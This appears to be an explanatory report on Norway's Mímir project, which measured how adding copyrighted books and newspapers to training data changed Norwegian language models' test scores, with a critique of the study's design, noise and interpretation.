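# What the Mímir project found about copyrighted text in training Norwegian language models

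## Why Norway ran the experiment, and which texts it compared

The Mímir project, a Norwegian research project, trained 17 language models in 2024 to measure how copyrighted books and newspapers affect a model's ability in Norwegian. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text by predicting which words come next. The National Library of Norway reported in *The Mímir Project* (2024) that models trained with the protected text scored on average 6.7 per cent higher than the model trained without it. Newspapers and nonfiction raised scores, while fiction lowered them slightly. The gain was smaller when training began from an existing model.

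### The commission

Norwegian writers had been pressing the government about artificial intelligence and copyright since 27 April 2023, when seven of their organisations asked the Ministry of Culture and Equality for a meeting. That August, the authors' union, Den norske Forfatterforening, told its members in *Leiarbrev august 2023* (2023) that it was naive to think Norwegian texts could have escaped use as training material, given how much Norwegian fiction was available digitally.

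By November, NFFO (2023), the organisation of nonfiction writers and translators, had asked the government to earmark 100 million kroner so that research groups could negotiate agreements with authors. It compared this sum with the fee the state pays authors for the lending of their books in public libraries, budgeted at 164.2 million kroner for 2024. The children's writers' organisation, NBU (2023), proposed the same scheme, and Forfatterforbundet, another authors' association, also insisted on payment. None of the three opposed a Norwegian language model. NFFO thought such a model would be of great value to society, and feared that foreign companies would otherwise dictate how machines handle Norwegian language and culture. But it held that training on protected works without an agreement was illegal, and it expected other companies to earn large sums later from what the researchers built.

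The organisation representing Norwegian rights holders took the demand for compensation to the government that same month. In response, the ministry asked the National Library on 8 December 2023 to start a joint research project on the value of copyright-protected material in training Norwegian models. The library was to use the findings to consider whether there were grounds for a compensation scheme, and possibly to draft one. NTNU's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content* (2024) reproduces the assignment in English. Authors' and publishers' organisations could follow the project. The next month, the ministry referred back to the assignment in its budget letter to the library, Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet's *Statsbudsjettet 2024* (2024). It also added 3 million kroner for language technology, partly so that Norwegian models would develop within the limits of copyright law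 and agreements.

Three institutions agreed on 5 January 2024 to do the work: the library, the Language Technology Group at the University of Oslo, and NorwAI, a research centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The library would build one collection of text with the protected material and one without. The two university groups would decide which models to train and how to test them. Sigma2 gave the project access to the LUMI supercomputer, and its *Mímir* (2025) describes the computing work. The partners left the compensation scheme out of the project.

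The final report was due on 1 July, which left six months for everything from gathering text to interpreting results. The project's members later wrote that the shortage of time had influenced every decision, and this helps explain several oddities in the design.

The library also had a stake in the outcome, though that is no reason to distrust the measurements. It held the texts and was to advise the ministry on paying for them. By 2025 it also had a new, funded role providing free language models for Norwegian society, as its AI adviser Brygfjeld (2025) explained in *A National Library, Language Models and Recilience*.

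### How a model learns from text

A language model consists of a fixed computing procedure and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each Mímir model had 7 billion parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short, common word is usually one token, and a long Norwegian compound is usually several. The library's technical report puts one step of training at about 2.5 million words. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), the project's research paper, puts the same step at 4 million tokens, so the average word took about 1.6 tokens.

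At every position in a text, the model gives a probability to each token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to the next batch of text.

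This procedure doesn't separate language from content. After the Norwegian words for "the capital of Norway is", a model lowers its penalty by expecting "Oslo", and it learns this through the same kind of adjustment that teaches it word order. This matters because some of the agreements behind the training text are based on the assumption that language and content can be separated.

The Mímir project trained models from scratch on each of its two large collections. These models started with random parameters, so whatever they can do in Norwegian comes from the collection they were trained on. The project also gave two models a warm start, meaning that training began from the parameters of Mistral 7B v0.1, an existing and mostly English model. Because the text used to train Mistral is unknown, the models trained from scratch make it much easier to tell what Norwegian books and newspapers contribute.

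### Where the texts came from

Few institutions had the books needed to run this comparison. Norwegian law requires the National Library to collect and preserve published material, according to NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*. Publishers must give the library copies of what they publish, under a rule known as legal deposit. The library began digitising its holdings in 2005. In 2025, according to Brygfjeld, 95 per cent of books and 85 per cent of newspapers were in digital form, but only 49 per cent of the books were open to everyone. Some of the collection is out of copyright and free for anyone to use, according to the National Library of Norway's *Datasets* page. The rest supplied the protected text for the experiment.

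Other texts came from the broadcasters NRK and TV 2 and the newspaper groups Amedia and Schibsted, under agreements with the library. The collections also included Wikipedia, computer code, public documents and web pages. Some of the web material came from the High Performance Language Technologies project, which gathers web text in many languages for training models.

To turn all this into training data, the library adapted the methods it had used for the Norwegian Colossal Corpus, an earlier public collection of Norwegian text. This saved time but brought some limitations. The library cleaned the texts, put them all into one format, and then removed duplicates. The same agency story can run in dozens of newspapers, and the same page can turn up in repeated web crawls. Such duplicates take up training time and make a model more likely to recite passages.

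The last step was sampling. English text is so plentiful that it could easily outweigh the Norwegian, so the library used each document's metadata to keep the languages in balance. This probably helps explain why the larger collection also has more text in other languages, which causes trouble later. Adding billions of Norwegian words means adding text in the other languages too, if they are to keep their share.

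### What extended adds to base

The result was two collections. *Base*, with 40.1 billion words, leaves out the in-copyright books and newspapers whose effect the study set out to measure. *Extended*, with 82.1 billion, includes them. The name used here for those books and newspapers is publisher-controlled text, for reasons that come at the end of this section. The word counts in the library's technical report give this breakdown:

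| Billions of words | Base | Extended | Added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Publisher-controlled books | 0 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Publisher-controlled newspapers | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| All other text | 40.1 | 55.0 | 14.9 |
| Total | 40.1 | 82.1 | 42.0 |

The publisher-controlled text consists of about 492,000 books, averaging some 37,000 words each, and almost 47 million newspaper documents, averaging fewer than 200. Books make up one per cent of the protected documents but two thirds of the protected words.

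Extended is larger than base by 42 billion words (last column of the table), and only about 27 billion of those are publisher-controlled. The other 15 billion, more than a third of the difference, are additional web text, code, Wikipedia text and old books in English, which have nothing to do with the dispute over payment. The exact split is slightly uncertain because the library also lists a combined selection of the books and newspapers at 26.1 billion words, while the parts add up to 27.1 billion. If the lower total is right, the open text grew by nearly 16 billion words.

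So the comparison changes two things at once. When a model trained on extended does better than one trained on base, the design can't show how much of the improvement comes from the books and newspapers and how much from the additional open text. Open text in other languages may not help much on Norwegian tests, but the project also scored translation and general knowledge, and the effect of the extra text would have to be measured separately.

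Removing the publisher-controlled text from extended would leave a third collection of about 55 billion words. Comparing a model trained on that collection with one trained on extended would isolate the effect of the protected text, but the project trained no such model. Its members considered a similar approach, removing one kind of protected text at a time from extended and training a new model on the rest, and estimated that comparing this approach with their own would take about five times the computing power. Instead, they trained the base model further on nine selections of publisher-controlled text, which avoids the extra open text but has its own difficulties.

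### What "copyrighted" meant

Base includes some copyrighted newspaper text, so the experiment did not compare a model trained on copyrighted text with one trained without any. In the English version of the technical report, the library describes base as "not containing copyrighted materials under the protection of Norwegian law", but a footnote to that sentence makes an exception for text covered by agreements with some newspapers. The library had made these agreements over the years, and they allowed it to use the newspapers' text for language technology (*språkteknologiformål*).

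The reasoning behind the exception is that such agreements concern the structure of the language, meaning the individual words and how they fit together, more than the content of the articles. The National Library of Norway (2025) uses similar wording in a template agreement for authors who let it put their books online without payment. This may accurately describe what the parties meant to permit, but it is harder to accept as a description of training, since a model trained on a newspaper article learns the facts in it along with the grammar. Licensed texts also remain under copyright, because a licence only gives permission to use them. De la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the agreements behind base are disputed.

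Base also contains a great deal of web text. Copyright arises when someone writes a text, with no need to register it, so a large part of any web crawl is protected work by people nobody asked for permission. The National Library of Norway's Norwegian version of the report, *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024), is worded more carefully than the English one and describes base as *i hovedsak* (mainly) without copyrighted content, but even "mainly" seems to overstate the case with so much web text in the collection.

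The study therefore measured the effect of adding a particular body of protected text to a mixture that already contained other protected text. The newspapers in base probably make the addition look less valuable than it would against a collection with no journalism, because a model gains less from more of a kind of text it already has. The extra open text in extended makes the addition look more valuable. Nobody has measured either effect, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

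The researchers later narrowed their description of the texts they studied. In the first preprint of their paper, in December 2024, they wrote of the impact of "copyrighted materials". In a later version they wrote of "publisher-controlled copyrighted corpora" (collections of text). The later phrase is much more accurate, because publishers control access to these books and newspapers, unlike the web pages in base. In the abstract of the conference version, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) also stated the finding cautiously, writing that adding books and newspapers tends to improve performance. The broader wording survived outside the research literature. Kopinor, which negotiates collective licences for Norwegian rights holders, later licensed such text for training. The preamble to its *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) credited Mímir with having established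 the "substantial value" of copyright-protected material as training data.

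## Adding all the protected text at once: training, scoring and results

To measure what the publisher-controlled text added as a whole, the Mímir project trained four models and gave them all the same tests. It trained two on base and two on extended, in each case one from scratch and one with a warm start. This report calls these four the main models, though De la Rosa and colleagues call them core models. The project made each of its other 13 models by further training one of these four.

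### Four models trained alike

Each main model uses the Mistral 7B architecture and trained for 64,000 steps of just over 4 million tokens each, or about 268 billion tokens in total. The extended dataset is about twice as large as the base dataset, so the same number of steps covers it about half as many times. De la Rosa and colleagues report about three passes over base and two over extended, but the National Library of Norway's figure of 2.5 million words per step implies nearly four passes over base.

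The extended model was therefore trained on no more text than the base model, but the text was more varied. If the training program drew evenly from the whole collection, about a third of the extended model's training text was publisher-controlled, and the model was trained on about a third less of everything else. The base model's extra passes over its data probably did it little harm. Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *Small Languages, Big Models*, cite earlier research in which four repetitions of the same data had no noticeable ill effect. Several of them also worked on Mímir.

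The models shared a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the base and extended models had used different tokenizers, they would have trained on different amounts of text in 64,000 steps, because tokenizers vary a good deal in how many tokens they use for the same text. Samuel and colleagues built one for the languages of Norway that uses an average of 1.22 tokens per word of Bokmål, the more common of the two written standards of Norwegian. The tokenizer of Mistral-Nemo, a later Mistral model, uses 1.79.

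Training all 17 models took 270,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on the LUMI supercomputer, the Idunn cluster and Google's TPU chips. Small numerical differences between machines could add up over a long run, so the researchers checked that the same training gave the same learning curve (the fall in the prediction penalty over time) on different hardware.

### From 28 tasks to one number

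There were few tests of Norwegian for models that generate text, so the project put together a suite of its own, NorEval. It had 28 tasks in nine groups, which the project calls skills:

- sentiment analysis, such as telling whether a review is positive or negative
- fairness and truthfulness
- reading comprehension
- world knowledge
- commonsense reasoning
- Norwegian language, mainly grammar and sentence structure
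- summarisation
- translation
- variation and readability, which covers how repetitive a model's text is, how long its sentences are and how many long words it uses.

*NorEval* (2025), a paper by researchers from Oslo and the National Library on a later version of the suite, explains two ways of getting an answer from a model. For a multiple-choice question, the testing program picks the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. For a task such as translation, the model writes a text and the program compares it with one written by a human.

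A model's results depend on how the request is worded and how many solved examples come before it. The Mímir researchers tried several wordings (prompts) for each task, with 0, 1, 4 or 16 examples, and kept the best result. They averaged these results within each skill to get a skill score from 0 to 100. The total score is the sum of the nine skill scores, with a maximum of 900.

Keeping the best result prevents one poorly worded prompt from lowering a model's score, but it also inflates the score, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. With five prompts and four different numbers of examples, the recorded score would be the highest of twenty. Both models got the same treatment, so most of this error should cancel out when one compares them.

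The sum is harder to defend because it gives equal weight to a point of accuracy on a quiz, a point of overlap with a reference translation and a point of lexical variety, which are different things. The library mentioned this problem in its technical report but used the sum anyway.

The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. Someone guessing at random would get about 48 on the suite's tests of sentiment and 20 on its commonsense questions, according to Samuel and colleagues. Mímir's total score includes such points. For the later version, the Oslo and National Library team rescaled each result so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 100:

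rescaled score = 100 × (score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

If a model's sentiment score rises from 60 to 70, where guessing gives 48.5, the improvement is 17 per cent on the original scale. After rescaling, the same change is a rise from 22 to 42, which nearly doubles the score. A figure like 6.73 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale was used.

The later *NorEval*, with 24 datasets, uses a second method of combining results, the Borda count, which gives each model points for its rank on each task and ignores the size of the differences. Among the 19 models tested, the two methods agreed on the five weakest but on only two of the top three. Mímir's main models were not among the 19, so there is no rescaled version of the project's result.

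### The gain from scratch

The total scores of the four main models were as follows:

| | Base | Extended | Difference | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| From scratch | 413.98 | 441.83 | 27.85 | 6.73% |
| Warm start | 480.28 | 482.98 | 2.70 | 0.56% |

Of the models trained from scratch, the one trained on the extended dataset scored 27.85 points more in total than the one trained on the base dataset. Averaged over the nine skills, the score rose from 46.0 to 49.1 on a 100-point scale. Some of the gain may come from the additional open text in the extended dataset.

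The gain was very uneven. Seven of the nine skill scores rose, while the scores for translation and for fairness and truthfulness fell. Sentiment analysis, Norwegian language and summarisation supplied about 25.5 of the 27.9 points. The other six skills together added less than two and a half points, so "protected text improves Norwegian models" is too broad a description of this result. Scores for world knowledge, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning changed little, though one might have expected half a million books to help most with these skills.

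The National Library of Norway also ranked the four main models on each metric and combined the ranks by skill. By that method, extended from scratch beats base from scratch in all nine skills, including the two in which its average score is lower. The evidence that protected text makes a model worse at translation, or less truthful, is therefore very weak. Extended from scratch does better overall under both methods.

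### How much could be chance

The project trained each main model once and ran no significance test. Single runs are normal in this field because of the cost, but two runs on the same text produce different models. The random starting parameters and the order of the texts differ between runs, which affects the scores.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tasks, a spread of half a point. The same spread would be 4.5 points in Mímir's total score. The gain when training from scratch is about six times that, and the gain after a warm start is less than 4.5 points.

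Estimates of this noise vary, however. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a lower one. When the researchers repeated the last tenth of a training run on three different sets of text, the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. But the three models shared the first nine tenths of their training, which must have kept them similar. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, accuracy varied greatly across eight full training runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. It still varied substantially when the researchers kept the texts in the same order and changed only the starting parameters.

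Scores on individual tasks are much noisier than averages. When Samuel and colleagues tested a Norwegian model during its training, it scored 89.2 on a sentiment test after 20,000 steps, 82.3 after 30,000 and 87.0 after 40,000. The three skills behind most of Mímir's gain rose by 8.5 points on average, which is not much more than the swings on that one test. All three are unlikely to have risen that far by chance, so the gain in models trained from scratch is probably real, but how much of it came from each skill is much less certain.

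*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from the last few saved versions of a model, because repeating a large training run costs too much. Mímir saved a version every 1,000 steps, so someone could estimate the noise by scoring the last ten or so versions of each main model, without any new training.

### Why a warm start nearly removes the gain

After a warm start, extended led base by 2.70 points. The library called the difference very small and said it needed further significance testing. Given the noise in other experiments, it is best to treat it as no difference. The fall from 28 points to 3 is far too large for that kind of noise to explain.

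Starting from Mistral raised the total score much more than adding the protected text did. The gain was 66 points for base and 41 for extended. Mistral 7B without further training scored 448.01, about 6 points more than the model trained from scratch on extended. Further training on base alone added 32 points to Mistral's score, and training on extended added 35.

The later NorEval results help to explain how a mostly English model can do so well. There, too, untouched Mistral 7B (39.7 on average) narrowly beat a model of the same size that Samuel and colleagues had trained from scratch on Norwegian text (38.5). But the two were good at different things:

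| Rescaled score | Mistral 7B | Norwegian model from scratch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentiment analysis | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 47.1 | 22.3 |
| Norwegian language | 23.4 | 53.2 |

A model can learn much of what the suite measures in English and apply it to Norwegian, so Mistral's high total score does not mean that it writes good Norwegian.

De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations for the shrinking gain. One is that Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more of any kind would add less. The other is that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have included some of the same protected works.

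#### Diminishing returns

The scores fit this explanation well. A warm start helped base, the weaker model, by 25 points more than it helped extended, as one would expect if earlier training and protected text partly provide the same benefits. Sentiment analysis may be a good example, since it is one of the three skills in which extended gained most from scratch, and Mistral is already strong in it. A general limit on the scores can't explain the difference, because even the best main model averaged only 54 out of 100 per skill.

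*ATLAS* (2025), a large study of training in many languages, provides some outside support. It compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch in one language with models that started from a multilingual one. The models with the multilingual start were better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Enough new text could therefore make up for the advantage of earlier training.

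Mímir's 268 billion tokens fall within that range, yet its warm-started models were still far ahead. The larger size of the Mímir models probably explains this. In *ATLAS*, the computing power needed to reach the crossover grows with the number of parameters, *N*, as *N*^1.65. Computing power is roughly 6 × *N* × the number of tokens, so the number of tokens needed grows as *N*^0.65. A model with 7 billion parameters is 3.5 times as large as one with 2 billion, so it would need about 2.3 times as many tokens, or between 325 and 640 billion. By this estimate, Mímir's training stopped well before the crossover. The estimate is rough, since *ATLAS* measured the prediction penalty and not test scores, and its warm start came from a multilingual model.

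Diminishing returns would also limit how much can be inferred from the result about current systems. The library noted that its models were 25 times smaller than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The leading models of 2026 are so much more capable that Mímir's percentages can't simply be applied to them.

#### Overlap with Mistral's training data

Norwegian books have ended up in the training data of some foreign models. In July 2026 the newspaper Klassekampen reported on a study of Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers have used to train several models, including Meta's Llama. Researchers at BI Norwegian Business School and OsloMet examined its Scandinavian titles. They found 21 of the 47 volumes of Margit Sandemo's series *Sagaen om Isfolket*, according to *«Sagaen om Isfolket» er brukt til å trene KI* (Eggesbø, 2026). In all, they found books published in Norway by 27 Norwegian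 authors, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI*. Terje Colbjørnsen of BI, who took part in the study, said nearly all the books were fiction.

This makes overlap plausible, but Books3 could explain very little of the missing gain. Sandemo had the most titles of any author from the Scandinavian publishers. Even if each of the 27 authors had 21 books in Books3, the total would be 567, compared with 492,000 in extended. Books3 also has no newspapers, and fiction did not raise scores in Mímir's own tests. The reports also don't list Mistral among the models trained on Books3.

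Mistral may have been trained on other collections with more Norwegian in them, but its score of 23.4 for Norwegian language is evidence against this. A model trained on a large share of Norway's books and newspapers should have done better on Norwegian grammar, punctuation and idioms.

Jia and Nagaraj used a more direct test in *Cloze Encounters*. They removed names from passages of books and had models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families fill them in. The models did significantly better on books in Books3 than on other books. Jia and Nagaraj did not test Mistral, but the same method would work on it with Norwegian books. Until someone tries this, diminishing returns is the better supported of the two explanations.

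Samuel and colleagues raise a related possibility, that Mistral-Nemo's undisclosed training data contained some of the test questions. If the same is true of Mistral 7B, it would have inflated the scores of both warm-started models and left less room for the protected text to improve them.

### After instruction tuning

Most models in practical use have had instruction tuning, a short further training on examples of instructions with good answers. Mímir gave each main model four passes over 5,000 such examples. All four models improved, and the gap between base and extended shrank again, to 2.9 per cent for the models trained from scratch and 0.1 per cent for those with a warm start.

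The National Library of Norway concluded that the main advantage comes from the original training data and that instruction tuning adds a consistent boost. The figures for the models trained from scratch don't quite fit this, because the base model must have gained more from tuning than the extended model. If both had gained the same number of points, the extended model would still have been 27.85 points ahead. For that to equal its 2.9 per cent lead after tuning, the base model would have needed a total score of about 960, but the maximum is 900. Perhaps part of the base model's deficit came from not giving answers in the expected form, which a few thousand examples can teach, rather than from weaker knowledge of Norwegian.

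But instruction tuning doesn't always help. In *NorEval*, it often lowered scores for Norwegian language and for translation into Norwegian, partly because the tuned models tended to answer in English, Swedish or Danish. The narrowing in Mímir may therefore depend on the particular 5,000 examples the project used.

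## Adding one kind of text at a time: newspapers, nonfiction, fiction and translations

The 28-point gain from base to extended can't be traced to particular texts, because the project added the books, the newspapers and about 15 billion words of open text together. To separate the effects of different kinds of protected text, the project made nine copies of the model it had trained from scratch on base and trained each one further on a different selection of publisher-controlled text. These nine are the subset models, which de la Rosa and colleagues call "domain-tuned" models.

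This design keeps the extra open text out of the comparison, but it has its own weaknesses, which matter most for the finding about fiction.

### Dividing the books and newspapers

The project made three comparisons, with three models for each:

- books, newspapers, and both together
- fiction, nonfiction, and nonfiction with newspapers
- books written in Norwegian ("original books"), translated books, and original books with newspapers.

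The three models in each group trained on the same type of hardware, but the first group used Google's chips and the other two used AMD's. Comparisons within a group are therefore slightly more reliable than comparisons between groups. The effect of the hardware is probably small, because the final prediction penalties in the project's hardware check differed by less than 0.05.

The library's catalogue gave the original language of most books, but the genre of far fewer. De la Rosa and colleagues therefore built a classifier with Doc2Vec, a method that represents documents as lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar wording. The classifier distinguished fiction from nonfiction with 98 per cent accuracy, and the researchers used it to label the remaining books. Even if it had labelled all 477,000 books in the two selections, a 2 per cent error rate would put only about 9,500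 in the wrong one. Such mistakes make the selections more alike, so they are unlikely to have created a difference between fiction and nonfiction.

The genre and language categories overlap, since a translated crime novel counts as both fiction and a translated book. The project did not publish the size of this overlap or train a model only on fiction originally written in Norwegian. The word counts are consistent with anywhere from about 0.6 to 5.3 billion words of such fiction.

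Each subset model trained for 10,000 more steps, or about 25 billion words, which is about a sixth of the base model's original training. The learning rate, which sets how far each step shifts the parameters, started at the base run's final value and fell to a tenth of that.

### The nine scores

The base model's total score was 413.98. The changes below are calculated from the total scores that de la Rosa and colleagues published. The number of passes is 25 billion words divided by the size of the selection.

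| Text added | Billions of words | Passes | Total score | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nonfiction and newspapers | 20.3 | 1.2 | 440.97 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | 2.8 | 440.35 | +6.4% |
| Original books and newspapers | 22.4 | 1.1 | 436.81 | +5.5% |
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | 1.0 | 435.64 | +5.2% |
| Original books | 13.4 | 1.9 | 427.87 | +3.4% |
| Nonfiction | 12.4 | 2.0 | 427.40 | +3.2% |
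| All books | 18.1 | 1.4 | 427.30 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 | 5.3 | 409.54 | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | 4.7 | 408.20 | −1.4% |

The four selections with newspapers did best, followed by the three that consist mostly of nonfiction. Only translated books and fiction lowered the score.

Fiction and translated books both had a negative effect in De la Rosa and colleagues' scores, although they write that fiction was the only addition that did. The mistake probably comes from the accompanying chart, which leaves out three of the nine models, including the one trained on translations.

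The best subset model came within a point of extended (441.83). But it was trained for 74,000 steps in all, compared with 64,000 for extended, so this doesn't mean that nonfiction and newspapers can replace the rest of the collection.

### What newspapers and nonfiction improved

The totals hide large movements in both directions. This table gives the change in each skill score, in points, for four of the models:

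| Skill | Newspapers | Nonfiction | Translated books | Fiction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment analysis | +7.0 | +6.8 | +2.7 | +4.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | −5.5 | +3.0 | −5.3 | −5.5 |
| Reading comprehension | −2.8 | −6.2 | −3.5 | −4.3 |
| World knowledge | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Commonsense reasoning | −2.1 | +0.8 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Norwegian language | +19.9 | +14.2 | +5.4 | +2.9 |
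| Summarisation | −3.2 | −2.9 | −4.9 | −4.0 |
| Translation | +11.3 | −2.7 | −4.6 | −4.3 |
| Variation and readability | +1.2 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +4.7 |
| Total | +26.4 | +13.4 | −4.4 | −5.8 |

The newspaper model gained a combined 31.2 points in Norwegian language and translation, more than its net gain across all skills. Its other seven skill scores fell by a combined 4.8 points, even though its sentiment analysis score rose.

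The most consistent of the nine results is the improvement in Norwegian language, the skill that covers correcting grammatical errors, placing commas and completing idioms. All seven selections with newspapers or nonfiction raised the score by 13 to 20 points. Edited prose that follows the written standard is a better source for these conventions than web text.

The translation gain is much less convincing. Newspapers make up over a third of the words in each of the three selections that combine them with books, yet all three models trained with those selections translated slightly worse than the base model. If adding newspapers improved translation, some of the gain should have remained.

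A likelier explanation is that the newspaper model happened to give its answers in a form that scores well. The form of the answers can change the score a great deal even when the ability to translate stays the same. The project's instruction tuning offers some evidence for this. The 5,000 examples covered reading comprehension, Norwegian culture, and words and expressions, with no category for translation, but they raised the base model's translation score from 41.6 to 58.8. In *NorEval*, a manual check of instruction-tuned models found that 40 to 44 per cent of the sampled translations into Norwegian contained redundant text, such as an offer of further help.

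This affects the main conclusion about newspapers. Without translation, the gains over base are as follows:

| Text added | Gain in the other eight skills |
|---|---:|
| Nonfiction and newspapers | 28.0 |
| Original books and newspapers | 23.7 |
| All books and newspapers | 23.2 |
| Original books | 16.6 |
| All books | 16.2 |
| Nonfiction | 16.1 |
| Newspapers | 15.1 |
| Translated books | 0.1 |
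| Fiction | −1.5 |

Newspapers alone are now no better than books alone, and the two together are clearly better than either. So the finding that newspapers help twice as much as books depends on one model's score on one skill, though the low rankings of fiction and translated books don't.

The National Library of Norway linked the benefit of protected text to factual content (*faktabasert innhold*). That fairly describes which books helped, but the models don't seem to have learned many more facts. None of the nine models gained a full point in world knowledge, and the nonfiction model gained nothing after two passes over 12.4 billion words. The quiz questions may have been a poor match for the books' content. Judging by these tests, though, nonfiction mainly taught the model to write correct Norwegian.

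### Losses in all nine models

Every subset model did worse than the base model in reading comprehension and summarisation. The summarisation result is odd because *NorEval* describes the test as summarising news articles, yet the model trained on newspapers lost 3.2 points on it.

It is also hard to reconcile with the result for extended, which gained 8.6 points in summarisation, nearly a third of its total gain, while the model trained on all the books and newspapers together lost 0.6 points. There are at least two possible explanations for extended's gain. The additional open text may have produced it, or protected text may help with summarising only when it is mixed with other text from the start of training. The results from the nine models are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, so a large part of the headline gain of 6.7 per cent remains unexplained.

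Losses shared by all nine subset models probably come more from the extra training than from the texts. A model that trains for a long time on one kind of text tends to lose some of what it learned from other kinds, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Base includes web pages, code and public documents, and the subset models trained on none of these during their last 10,000 steps.

### The missing control

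The project had no control model for the extra training, such as a tenth copy of the base model trained for 10,000 more steps on the base collection with the same falling learning rate. Each change in the tables therefore combines the effect of a kind of text with the effect of training for longer.

More training on ordinary text usually improves a model, especially as the learning rate falls towards zero. A control model given such training would therefore probably have scored higher than base. If so, newspapers and nonfiction helped less than the percentages suggest, and fiction and translations did worse. All nine models also improved in sentiment analysis, Norwegian language, and variation and readability, but a control might have done so too.

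The missing control doesn't affect comparisons between the subset models, since they all had the same number of extra training steps. The 19-point gap between the nonfiction and fiction models is therefore better evidence than the fiction model's 5.8-point drop from the base model. That drop may also be due to chance, because it is small and the project trained each model only once.

### Fiction and the "Jon Fosse paradox"

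Two skills account for almost the whole gap between nonfiction and fiction. Nonfiction leads by 11.3 points in Norwegian language and by 8.5 in fairness and truthfulness. Fiction is slightly ahead in the other seven skills combined.

Fiction produced the highest score of the nine for variation and readability and the lowest for Norwegian language. The National Library of Norway called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian writer who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023. The library did not explain the name, but Fosse's seven-part novel *Septology* has no full stops, so it would score poorly on a test of punctuation.

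The design of the tests makes this result less surprising. The comma test takes two versions of a sentence, one with correct punctuation, and checks which one the model gives a higher probability. Novelists use commas for rhythm, write fragments and let characters speak ungrammatically. A model trained on their books should therefore give unusual punctuation a higher probability, which will lower its score, though it can still have learned a wide vocabulary. The fiction model still scored 2.9 points higher than the base model in Norwegian language, but this was a smaller improvement than the other texts produced.

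The score for variation also includes readability. Dialogue tends to have short sentences and common words, so some of the 4.7-point gain may reflect simpler text rather than richer text.

The lead in fairness and truthfulness, a skill that covers social bias and the repetition of common misconceptions, is harder to interpret. The newspaper and fiction models scored almost exactly the same (both 48.0), so invented stories don't seem to make a model less truthful.

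Translated books may have done badly mainly because so many of them are novels. Their scores are within 2.5 points of fiction's in every skill. Their average length of 49,000 words is also closer to fiction's 45,000 than to nonfiction's 34,000. The result therefore doesn't show that translated Norwegian is worse training material than original Norwegian. Testing that would require comparing translated novels with novels originally written in Norwegian, and doing the same for nonfiction.

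### Repetition and dose

All nine models trained on the same amount of text, so the training program repeated the smaller selections more often. It repeated fiction and translated books most, and these are also the two selections that lowered the score. The National Library of Norway reports over five passes for them and about two for newspapers. These figures differ slightly from the ones calculated above.

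Repetition alone probably didn't do much harm, since the fiction model went through its texts only slightly more than the four times that earlier research found harmless. But the model finished its training on 42 billion tokens of fiction alone, and the texts a model trains on last have the most influence on how it writes. By comparison, the extended model trained on roughly 17 billion tokens of fiction, about 6 per cent of its data, mixed with other texts.

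Fiction seems to do much less damage in a mixture. The model trained on all books, where fiction makes up 29 per cent of the words, scored 427.30, almost the same as the 427.40 for nonfiction alone. Among the models that also trained on newspapers, though, the one with all books scored 5.3 points lower than the one with only nonfiction. But those two models trained on different hardware, and the selection of nonfiction and newspapers has about 5 million fewer newspaper documents than the full newspaper selection, for reasons the project did not give.

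Cutting every selection to 4.7 billion words, the size of the smallest, would remove the difference in repetition. The library was unsure whether the same trends would then appear.

### Tests without stories

The project tested the effect of fiction with tasks that have little to do with it, a problem that even a perfect training design would not have fixed. NbAiLab's *mimir-evaluation-suite*, the project's published test code, has no task for writing a story, following a plot or describing a scene. Several tasks come from journalism or broadcasting instead: professional reviews, news summaries, headlines from the newspaper VG and quizzes from NRK. NbAiLab now advises against using this version and refers users to the improved NorEval.

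In the technical report, the National Library of Norway acknowledged that the lack of a proper way to assess creative ability in Norwegian might bias the test suite towards tasks that are commercially valuable and easy to automate. De la Rosa and colleagues called for tests of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language, and for separate studies of genres such as fantasy and historical fiction.

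The later *NorEval* partly does this. It has models rewrite texts, for example in a different tone or for a particular audience, and a larger language model compares the answers in pairs, with a human-written text as a reference. The larger model's choices matched human preferences in only half of 48 comparisons, or two thirds with ties excluded. LTG Oslo's *NorEval dashboard* describes a newer version with 35 tasks in five areas, none of them creative writing.

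Heavy further training on novels didn't improve a small model's average result on a set of mostly practical tasks, but no one has tested whether it made the model better at telling stories. Nobody outside the project can test this on the fiction model, because the project decided not to release the models it had trained on protected text.

### Removing one kind of text instead

As an alternative, the project's members considered removing one kind of protected text at a time from the extended dataset and retraining. This would solve most of the problems above, because the protected text would be part of a normal mixture throughout training, with no extra steps and no block of novels at the end.

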